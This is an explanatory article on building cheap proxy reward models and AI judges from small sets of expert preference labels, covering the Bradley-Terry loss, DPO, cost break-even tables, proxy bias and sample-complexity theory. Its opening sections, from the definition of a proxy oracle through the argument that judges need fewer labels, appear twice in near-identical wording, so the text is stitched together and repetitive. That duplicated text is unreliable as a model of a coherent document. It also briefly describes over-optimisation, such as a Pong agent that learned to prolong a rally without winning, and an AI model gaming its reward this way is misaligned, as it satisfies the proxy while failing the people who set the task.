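# Building cheap proxy reward oracles to reduce expert preference queries

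## What a proxy reward oracle is and what it replaces

A proxy reward oracle is a cheap automatic judge that scores or compares a language model's answers in place of an expert. Developers train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate good answers that people have written, and finally on judgements of which of two answers is better. This last stage can require tens of thousands of judgements, and if each has to come from a physician or a senior programmer, the labelling can cost more than the computing. To reduce that cost, developers can buy a small number of expert judgements, fit a cheaper judge to them, and get the remaining judgements from it. In machine learning, "oracle" usually means any source that answers queries during training. "Proxy" means that this one substitutes for another, and that its answers may be wrong.

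### From one verdict to a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice make up a *preference pair*. The pair doesn't record whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the caveat or the length, so a judge trained on such pairs has to learn this from many of them.

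The *expert* is whatever source a study treats as correct, and an *expert query* is one request for its judgement. A query can ask for a choice between two answers, as here, or for a score for a single answer, such as 0 to 5. These take different amounts of work, so a count of queries is hard to interpret without knowing which kind was used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Training on comparisons also worked much better than training on scores in its simulated robotics tasks, though neither had a consistent advantage on Atari games.

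A *reward model* is a model trained on preference pairs to give each answer a numerical score. To build one, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. The labels contain no numbers, only choices, so the training needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

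$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $r$ the score. The chance that the expert prefers one answer is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between the two scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

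$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a predicted probability of 0.82 that the annotator prefers Ramaphosa. The loss on this pair is 0.20 if the annotator chooses Ramaphosa and 1.70 if the annotator chooses Zuma. With equal scores, it would be 0.69 either way. The size of the correction to the score difference is one minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.18 if the annotator chooses Ramaphosa and 0.82 if the annotator chooses Zuma. A label that the model already predicts with confidence changes it very little, which matters when paying for each label.

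The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the label exactly as well. A reward model's score therefore has no meaning on its own, and the labels do not determine how scores for different prompts compare. The formula also assumes that a single scale of quality underlies all the choices. But annotators disagree, and their pooled verdicts can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, however large the difference in quality.

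A reward model is one possible proxy. Another is an *AI judge*, a language model prompted or fine-tuned to write evaluations of answers, typically a justification followed by a score or a choice.

### How the verdicts train the policy

The *policy* is the language model or other agent being trained. It can learn from the judge in two main ways.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

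$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far its distribution over answers has drifted from the starting one. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits the size of each single update. Training of this kind samples new answers at every step and each needs a score at once, which no human expert could supply. Some stand-in is unavoidable here, whatever the budget.

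The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy trained only to maximise the model's score will tend towards answers the model overrates. *Over-optimisation* is training that raises the proxy's score while quality, as judged by the expert, stalls or falls. Christiano and colleagues saw the underlying problem in the game Pong. When they trained the reward model only on clips from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Labels collected throughout training worked better. Such data is *on-policy*, meaning that the answers (or here, the play) come from the policy being trained.

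*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) avoids the separate reward model in the training loop. The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

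where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. What remains can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The policy now learns from preference pairs by ordinary supervised training, and its own probabilities play the part of the scores.

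A proxy is also useful without reinforcement learning, because DPO still needs labeled preference pairs and a proxy can label them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, drew 25 answers per prompt from a policy, ranked them with a reward model, and used the top and bottom answers as a new preference pair for DPO.

### Two ways to save expert queries

One way to reduce expert queries is to keep the judge fixed, whether it is a panel of physicians or a costly commercial model, and either select the prompts and answers whose labels will improve the policy most or find a training loss that gets more out of each label. The alternative is to use the expert's labels to build the judge itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* and observe that most earlier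 work on reducing queries treated the judge as fixed. When that work did use a cheap judge, it was often a ready-made model for comparing answers, such as PairRM, which had itself required a large amount of high-quality preference data.

Suppose a training run needs 20,000 labelled pairs. Better selection might reduce this to 10,000, but the expert would still have to label every one. A proxy trained on 1,000 expert labels could label all 20,000, and another 20,000 the next month, for the cost of running it, though those labels would only be as good as the proxy. The two approaches also call for different examples. A pair that would teach the policy a great deal may be worthless for training the proxy if the proxy already ranks it correctly and with confidence. Chen and colleagues regard the approaches as compatible, but we focus here on building the proxy.

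*Seed data* is the small labelled set available before any new expert query. The *query budget* is the number of expert queries allowed. It must include queries used for validation and testing, which are easy to leave out when reporting how many queries were saved. *Active selection* means using a rule, rather than random sampling, to choose which items the expert judges. An *audit set* consists of expert-labelled items kept out of training and used only to test the proxy or the policy.

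### Why a judge might need fewer labels than a policy

The plan makes sense only if training a judge takes fewer expert labels than training the policy directly. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that it does, because judging is closer to classification. The judge chooses between two answers, or among half a dozen scores, while the policy has to get hundreds of successive words right. But Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model cannot contain more information about the expert's preferences than the labels it came from, so any benefit has to come from the judge being easier to learn.

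Their experiments give some support to the idea that it is. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts using human preference labels. In one arm, they trained the policy directly on the labels with DPO. In the other, they used the same labels to train a reward model, which then labelled fresh answers from the policy for DPO. Both arms used the same data, starting model and optimiser, but the reward model arm produced better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. The gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points even as they repeatedly cut the size of the training set.

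They then looked for tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. For two-word summaries, with GPT-4o supplying the labels, a further round of training with the reward model improved on plain DPO by about one point at most. There was no gain when ROUGE-L replaced the human verdicts. ROUGE-L is a formula that measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear, in order, in the model's summary. To predict the score, a judge would in effect have to memorise the reference summaries, and a model that had done so could write them out. The hypothesis predicts both results. I would put more weight on the ROUGE-L result, because extra DPO training still raised the score a little there, so the policy could still improve, whereas two-word summaries may just leave little to improve.

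## What a proxy reward oracle is and what it replaces

A proxy reward oracle is a cheap automatic judge that scores or compares a language model's answers in place of an expert. A language model first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate good answers that people have written, and finally learns from verdicts on which of two answers is better. This last stage can use tens of thousands of verdicts, and if each has to come from a physician or a senior programmer, the labelling can cost more than the computing. To reduce that cost, developers can buy a small number of expert verdicts, fit a cheaper judge to them, and get the remaining verdicts from that judge. In machine learning, an "oracle" is any source that answers queries during training. "Proxy" means that this one stands in for another and may be wrong.

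### From one verdict to a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice make up a *preference pair*. The pair doesn't record whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the caveat or the length, so a judge trained on such pairs has to learn that from many of them.

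The *expert* is whatever source a study treats as correct, and an *expert query* is one request for its judgement. A query can ask for a choice between two answers, as here, or for a score for a single answer, say from 0 to 5. The two kinds take different amounts of work, so a count of queries means little unless you know which kind was counted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Training on comparisons also worked much better than training on scores in their simulated robotics tasks, though neither had a consistent advantage on Atari games.

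A *reward model* is a model trained on preference pairs to give each answer a numerical score. To build one, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. The labels contain no numbers, only choices, so the training needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

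$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $r$ the score. The chance that the expert prefers one answer is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between the two scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

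$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that the annotator prefers Ramaphosa is 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the annotator chooses Ramaphosa and 1.70 if the annotator chooses Zuma. With equal scores, it would be 0.69 either way. The size of the correction to the score difference is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.18 if the choice is Ramaphosa and 0.82 if it is Zuma. A label that the model already predicts with confidence therefore changes it very little, which matters when each label has to be paid for.

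The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the label just as well. A reward model's score therefore has no meaning on its own, and the labels do not determine how scores for different prompts compare. The formula also assumes that all the choices reflect a single scale of quality. But annotators disagree, and their pooled preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. To allow for some human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, however large the difference in quality.

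A reward model is one possible proxy. Another is an *AI judge*, a language model prompted or fine-tuned to evaluate answers in writing, typically by giving a justification and then a score or a choice.

### How the verdicts train the policy

The *policy* is the language model, or other agent, in training. It can learn from a judge by two main routes.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

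$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far its distribution over answers has drifted from the starting one. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. A widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits the size of each single update. Training of this kind keeps sampling new answers and each needs a score at once, which no human expert could supply. Some stand-in is unavoidable here, whatever the budget.

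The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. A policy trained only to maximise the reward model's score will tend towards answers that the model overrates. *Over-optimisation* is training that raises the proxy's score while quality, as judged by the expert, stalls or falls. Christiano and colleagues saw a clear case of the underlying problem in the game Pong. When they trained the reward model only on clips from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Labels collected throughout training worked better. Such data is *on-policy*, meaning that it comes from answers (or here, play) generated by the policy being trained.

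*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model in the loop. The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

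where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. What remains can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The policy now learns by ordinary supervised training, with its own probabilities in the role of the scores.

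A proxy can be useful even without reinforcement learning, because DPO still needs labeled preference pairs and a proxy can label them. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) drew 25 answers per prompt from a policy, ranked them with a reward model, and used the top and bottom answers as a new preference pair for DPO.

### Two ways to save expert queries

There are two ways to reduce the number of preference queries an expert answers. The first keeps a fixed judge, such as a panel of physicians or a costly commercial model, and either selects the prompts and answers whose labels will improve the policy most or uses a training loss that gets more out of each label. The second uses the expert's verdicts to build a judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*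 and observe that most earlier work on saving queries treated the judge as fixed. When that work used a cheap judge, it was sometimes a ready-made model such as PairRM, which compares answers and had itself required a large amount of high-quality preference data.

Suppose a training run needs 20,000 labelled pairs. Selecting pairs better might reduce this to 10,000, but the expert would still have to label every one. A proxy built on 1,000 expert labels could label all 20,000, and another 20,000 the next month, for the cost of running it, but those labels would be only as good as the proxy. The two approaches also need different examples. A pair that would greatly improve the policy may be worthless for training the proxy if the proxy already ranks it correctly and with confidence. Research on proxy reward oracles is about building the proxy, though Chen and colleagues expect that one could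 combine the two approaches.

*Seed data* is the small labelled set available before any new expert query. The *query budget* is the total number of expert queries allowed, including those used for validation and testing, which are easy to leave out when reporting a reduction in queries. *Active selection* means using a rule, rather than random sampling, to choose which items the expert judges. An *audit set* is a set of expert-labelled items kept out of training and used only to test the proxy or the policy.

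### Why a judge might need fewer labels than a policy

The plan makes sense only if a judge can learn what it needs from fewer expert labels than the policy would. Chen and colleagues offer the intuitive hypothesis that it can, because judging is closer to classification. The judge chooses between two answers, or among half a dozen scores, while the policy has to get hundreds of successive words right. But Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model cannot contain more information about the expert's preferences than the labels it came from. Any benefit therefore has to come from the judge being easier to learn.

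Their experiments give some evidence that it is. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts using human preference labels. In one arm, the policy learned from the labels directly through DPO. In the other, the same labels trained a reward model, which then labelled new answers from the policy for DPO. Both arms used the same starting model and optimiser, but the one with the reward model produced better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. Its win rate stayed roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher even with small fractions of the training set.

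They then tried tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. On two-word summaries labelled by GPT-4o, a further round of training with the reward model improved on plain DPO by about one point at best. There was no gain when the labels came from ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear, in order, in the model's summary. To predict ROUGE-L, a judge would in effect have to memorise the reference summaries, and a model that had memorised them could write them out. The hypothesis predicts both results, but the ROUGE-L result is probably stronger evidence. Extra DPO training still raised the ROUGE-L score a little, so the policy had not hit a ceiling, whereas two-word summaries may leave little to improve.

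*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar advantage in a simplified linear setting. Each answer has $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect its true quality, and there are $n$ labelled comparisons. Learning the reward first can reduce the error to the order of $k \log d / n$, while the error of DPO is at least of the order of $d/n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, then, ignoring constants, DPO needs about a hundred times as many labels to reach the same error. This result depends on quality really being that sparse. The paper also shows that if the reward model is too limited to represent the expert's true preferences and the policy is not, then with unlimited data DPO does at least as well as learning the reward first, because the reward model only loses information. This could easily apply to a proxy, which is often a small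 model.

A policy trained with DPO can also act as a judge, with its probability ratios as scores, but it often judges less accurately than a separate reward model trained on the same labels. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, and so disputes that having to learn both explains the gap. Razin and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. As a judge, it ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, against 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it could not produce a single correct cycle. The paper traces the usual weakness of such judges to their reliance on the particular words of an answer, which makes them less accurate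 when the same content is paraphrased.

So a model can learn to judge without learning to write, as the hypothesis requires. But the better performance of separate reward models is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than Swamy and colleagues think. None of this work measures how many expert labels a judge needs before its verdicts are good enough to train a policy. Measuring that requires experiments with small query budgets.

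### How the idea developed

Christiano and colleagues built the forerunner of today's proxies to train agents that moved simulated robots and played Atari games. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss predicted their choices, and the agent trained on the model's scores. Human feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With 700 human comparisons per robotics task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On Atari, results were mixed with 5,500 comparisons per game, and the agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert.

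The paper estimates that 5,000 labels took about five hours to collect and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. It concludes that reducing queries further was already bringing diminishing returns. That reasoning does not apply when specialists need several minutes to read one answer.

In 2022 and 2023 developers began to replace human annotators with language models. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, had a model choose the less harmful of two answers using written principles, and the UltraFeedback dataset of 2023 collected GPT-4's ratings of answers from many other models. This removed people from much of the labelling, but each judgment from a large commercial model still costs money, and a fixed dataset contains answers from models other than the policy being trained. In July 2024 Chen and colleagues asked how to build the judge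 itself from a few thousand seed examples and a query budget of about the same size. They trained a small evaluator on expert scores for the policy's own answers.

The "expert" in that study was GPT. Christiano and colleagues used a contractor with no special training, sometimes one of the authors, and in many runs a program that read the game's true reward. Swamy and colleagues used human labels in some experiments and GPT-4o labels in others. A reduction in calls to GPT may not mean a similar reduction in queries to a human specialist.

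## Working out whether a proxy will save money

If a training run needs $N$ labels and the expert charges $c_E$ for each, direct labelling costs $c_E N$. A developer who builds a proxy still has to buy a total of $m$ expert labels to train the proxy, choose between versions of it (validation) and fill the audit set. The developer also pays a fixed cost $F$ for computing and engineers' time, and $c_P$ for each item the proxy judges.

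$$C_{\text{direct}} = c_E N, \qquad C_{\text{proxy}} = c_E m + F + c_P N$$

The two costs are equal at

$$N^* = \frac{c_E m + F}{c_E - c_P}$$

and the proxy is cheaper for any longer run. When the proxy's price is tiny compared with the expert's, $N^*$ is close to $m + F/c_E$. That is the number of expert labels that went into the proxy, plus the number that the fixed cost would have bought.

The formula includes only one proxy judgement per label, but a label often needs more. Swamy and colleagues scored 25 answers for every preference pair they kept. If each label takes $k$ judgements, $k c_P$ replaces $c_P$, and the proxy can't save money once $k c_P$ reaches $c_E$. The formula also treats a proxy's label as being as good as an expert's. If the proxy's labels are worse, an apparent saving can become a loss.

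### What labels cost

Crowd workers are cheap when the items are short. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), workers on the recruitment site Prolific labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech at £9 an hour, or 8.3 cents a comment. But some of the work may be unusable. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" was singular or plural, at a nominal 41 cents per example. The researchers paid everyone but kept only some workers' answers, so each usable example cost 93 cents, compared with 69 cents for local students.

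Neither task involved comparing two answers, which takes more reading. For general comparisons, the labelling company Digital Divide Data quotes from well under a dollar to several dollars, and another vendor's guide, *RLHF for Enterprise LLMs*, quotes 10 to 50 cents. Both are undated sales pages. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts a human judgement at $5, but only to illustrate how evaluation costs add up.

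The cost of lawyers' judgements is better documented. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,539 rubric scores (points awarded against a checklist) and 1,530 pairwise choices from practising lawyers judging legal work written by Claude Opus 4.6. They value the lawyers' time at about $48,500, or just under $16 a judgement, using $1,000 an hour for lawyers from partner firms and $125 an hour for those who came through the data company Snorkel AI. Much of the work was pro bono, so this is an estimate of what the time was worth, not what was paid. Comparisons took less than half as long as rubric scores, so if the same mix of lawyers did both, a comparison cost at most about $10.50. The comparisons were also more informative. Yang and colleagues had prompted Claude to write at three levels of quality, and the comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank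 correlation of 0.91, against 0.15 for the rubrics.

Prices for physicians are much less certain. *RLHF for Enterprise LLMs* quotes $1.50 to $8.00 or more for a medical, legal or financial task. Li's *Data Annotation for LLM Fine-Tuning*, also a vendor's guide, gives $60,000 for 600 high-quality annotations, or $100 each. The two prices are probably for quite different tasks.

AI judgements are far cheaper than human ones. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. The crowd workers cost nearly eighty times as much. Comparing two long answers involves much more text than labelling one comment, so a cent per comparison is a more cautious guess. The price gap is smaller when the "expert" is also a model. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), GPT-5 was used as the expert, and GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, was the cheap judge at about a sixteenth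 of the price.

### Break-even for crowd workers and physicians

Suppose a developer needs 20,000 labelled pairs. The proxy requires 1,000 expert comparisons for training, 200 for validation and 300 for the audit set, so $m$ is 1,500. Computing and a few days of an engineer's time cost $5,000, and each proxy judgement costs one cent. These figures are assumptions, but they show how much the savings depend on the expert's price.

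| Price of one expert comparison | Direct labelling, 20,000 pairs | With a proxy | Break-even run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $2,000 | $5,350 | 57,200 pairs |
| $0.50 | $10,000 | $5,950 | 11,700 pairs |
| $10 | $200,000 | $20,200 | 2,000 pairs |
| $100 | $2,000,000 | $155,200 | 1,550 pairs |

Fifty cents is a plausible price for a crowd worker's comparison. At that price, the proxy saves about 40%, and most of its cost is paying the engineer. If the developer scores 25 answers for each pair, the break-even point rises to 23,000 pairs and the saving disappears. At ten cents per comparison, the proxy saves nothing even if the developer scores fewer answers.

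Ten dollars is a reasonable estimate for a physician's label, since it is close to the upper limit for lawyers and a little above the vendor's quoted range. At that price, the proxy saves 90%, and scoring 25 answers per pair barely changes the break-even point. Most of the remaining cost is the 1,500 expert labels, so saving more would require reducing the number needed. Even at $1.50 per label, the bottom of the vendor's range, the proxy breaks even at only about 4,900 pairs.

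When the expert is GPT-5, training a proxy is hard to justify on cost alone. If a comparison cost one cent with GPT-5 and a sixteenth of that with the proxy, the developer would need about 535,000 comparisons to recover the $5,000. Experiments that save GPT calls, such as Chen and colleagues', are therefore mostly of interest as tests of methods that could save a person's time.

A proxy also gets cheaper with reuse. Suppose the developer trains a new policy every month and buys 300 fresh expert labels each time to update the proxy on that policy's answers. If the update takes little extra work, each later round costs about $3,200 at the physician's price, compared with $200,000 for direct labelling. At 50 cents per label, it costs $350 compared with $10,000, so a proxy that barely pays for itself in the first month can still be worth building.

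Time may matter as much as money. If each comparison takes four minutes, one physician would need about 167 eight-hour days to make 20,000 comparisons and 12.5 days to make 1,500.

The table fixes $m$ at 1,500, but the right number depends on prices too. *Causal Judge Evaluation* derives a rule for a related problem, in which a developer wants to estimate the average quality of a model's answers from many cheap scores and a few expensive labels. The best ratio of expensive labels to cheap scores is

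$$\sqrt{\frac{c_P}{c_E}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{cal}}$ is the variance that comes from having few expensive labels to calibrate the cheap judge, and $\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}$ the variance that comes from testing on a limited number of prompts. With GPT-5 as the expert, the rule called for expensive labels on about 17% of items. The study had used 5%, which still ranked models with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything with GPT-5. Because of the square root, the share falls more slowly than the price. If the expert cost 1,000 times as much as the judge and the variances stayed the same, the best share would be about 2%.

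### Errors that more proxy labels do not remove

An expert's individual verdicts are noisy, but pooling more of them reduces the error. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers' individual comparisons favoured the answer written to be better only 67% of the time, yet the pooled comparisons put the quality levels in nearly the right order. A proxy's labels are noisy too, but they can also be wrong in the same direction every time, and collecting more of them doesn't correct that bias.

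Suppose the developer wants to know how often the expert prefers one style of answer to another, and the true rate is $p$. With $n$ independent expert labels, the mean squared error of the estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

If the proxy prefers that style at a rate of $p+b$, the mean squared error from $M$ proxy labels is

$$b^2 + \frac{(p+b)(1-p-b)}{M}$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as $M$ grows, but $b^2$ doesn't change. The table gives the typical error (the square root of these quantities) for a true rate of 60% and a proxy that is 5 points too favourable.

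| Number of labels | Typical error, expert | Typical error, proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 5.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 5.0 points |

On this one question, 96 expert labels give as accurate an estimate as an unlimited number of proxy labels. Matching the proxy would take 600 expert labels if its bias were 2 points, but only 24 if its bias were 10 points.

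Biases of more than 10 points seem to occur. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested AI judges on pairs of answers that differed in whether they used markdown, the markup for headings and bullet points. Two people gave 60 verdicts on 30 pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 points more often. The sampling error on 60 human verdicts is about 12 points either way, so chance could explain part of the 17-point gap but not the whole 40-point gap.

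A preference dataset has to settle many such questions at once, which helps the proxy. If the labels divide evenly among $K$ questions and an answer to one reveals nothing about the others, the number of expert labels that matches the proxy at its best is

$$n_{\text{match}} = K\,\frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}$$

With 200 questions and a bias of 5 points on each, that comes to 19,200 labels. The comparison in the physician example is then roughly fair, because 20,000 expert labels would be about as accurate as the proxy and cost ten times as much. With a bias of 10 points, 4,800 expert labels would match the proxy's accuracy for $48,000, so the proxy, at $20,200, really saves $27,800. At 17 points, about 1,660 expert labels would match it for $16,600, so the proxy loses money. The developer could have got nearly the same accuracy from the 1,500 expert labels used to build it.

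This formula isn't suited to planning, because real questions overlap and nobody knows $K$ in advance. But it does show that a fair estimate of savings compares the proxy's cost with the cost of enough expert labels to train an equally good policy, rather than with the cost of replacing every proxy label with an expert's.

More expert training labels can reduce some of a proxy's bias, namely the part that comes from having seen too few examples. They may do little about a habit from pretraining, or about a distinction that the model is too small to make. Adding more judges helps only if their errors differ. As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes, correlated errors can reduce a large panel of AI judges to a few effective votes. The standard formula for $n$ equally reliable judges whose errors have correlation $\rho$ gives

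$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

so 32 judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones. Even that is generous, because the formula describes only variance. A bias that all the judges share would survive any number of them.

So the price ratio alone doesn't determine whether a proxy will save money. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) studied how to mix a cheap rater with an expensive one when measuring a model's quality. Apart from price, the benefit depended on how much the expensive rater's scores varied, how large the cheap rater's errors were, and whether those errors were concentrated on certain items, which the developer could then send to the expert. Mixing can also improve quality. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that reward models trained on a chosen mixture of human and AI labels did 7 to 13% better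 on the benchmark RewardBench than those trained on either kind alone. Some estimators also use a small expert sample to remove the bias from the average of the cheap rater's scores.

### When proxy data provably reduces the expert data needed

*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza et al., 2025) examines when a large set of cheap preference pairs is guaranteed to reduce the number of expert pairs that a policy needs. The proxy is a separate, less skilled rater, such as a student doctor standing in for an experienced one, so it brings information of its own, as an AI judge does from pretraining. Zhu et al. point out that proxy pairs alone, even an infinite number of them, can only produce the policy that the proxy would like best, so some expert data is always necessary.

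Their conditions concern two policies, the one that is ideal by the expert's preferences, $\pi^\dagger$, and the one that is ideal by the proxy's, $\tilde\pi$. For each prompt, a policy has a response pattern, meaning the probabilities it assigns to all possible answers. The main condition is that for any two prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$d\big(\pi^\dagger(\cdot\mid x_1),\,\pi^\dagger(\cdot\mid x_2)\big) \le L\; d\big(\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid x_1),\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid x_2)\big)$$

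where $d$ measures the distance between response patterns and $L$ is a constant. If the proxy treats two prompts alike, the right-hand side is zero, so the expert must treat them alike too. If the proxy treats them slightly differently, the expert's responses may differ by at most $L$ times as much. The proxy can give the wrong answer to every prompt and still satisfy this, as long as it groups the prompts correctly.

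The proxy must produce every response pattern that the expert does, though perhaps for the wrong prompts. For example, a student doctor may order a blood test for the wrong patient but still knows how to order one. The proxy's patterns must also be describable with a small number of dimensions, $D$. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is reasonable in medicine, since few strings of words are sentences and even fewer are valid medical advice.

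Under these conditions, the expert's policy is the proxy's policy with a small correction in the middle. The training has two stages:

1. The developer uses DPO on the proxy's pairs to train a policy with a narrow middle section. One part of the network compresses the prompt into a point described by $D$ numbers, and another turns that point into a response pattern.
2. The developer freezes both parts and uses the expert's pairs to train only an adapter between them, which moves each point to where the expert would have put it.

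The number of expert pairs that guarantees a good adapter grows as

$$\frac{D}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{C\sqrt{D}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D}\log\frac{C'\sqrt{D}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable gap between the loss on the expert's training pairs and the loss on new ones, and $C$ and $C'$ depend on how smooth the functions are. This leaves out a term for the desired level of confidence. Without the proxy, the bound has nearly the same form, but a much larger number $D'$ replaces $D$. It is the dimension of a general-purpose numerical representation of the prompt. Because the dimension appears in the exponent, the difference is enormous. With every constant set to 1 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the expression is about 2,300 for one dimension and about 9 billion for five.

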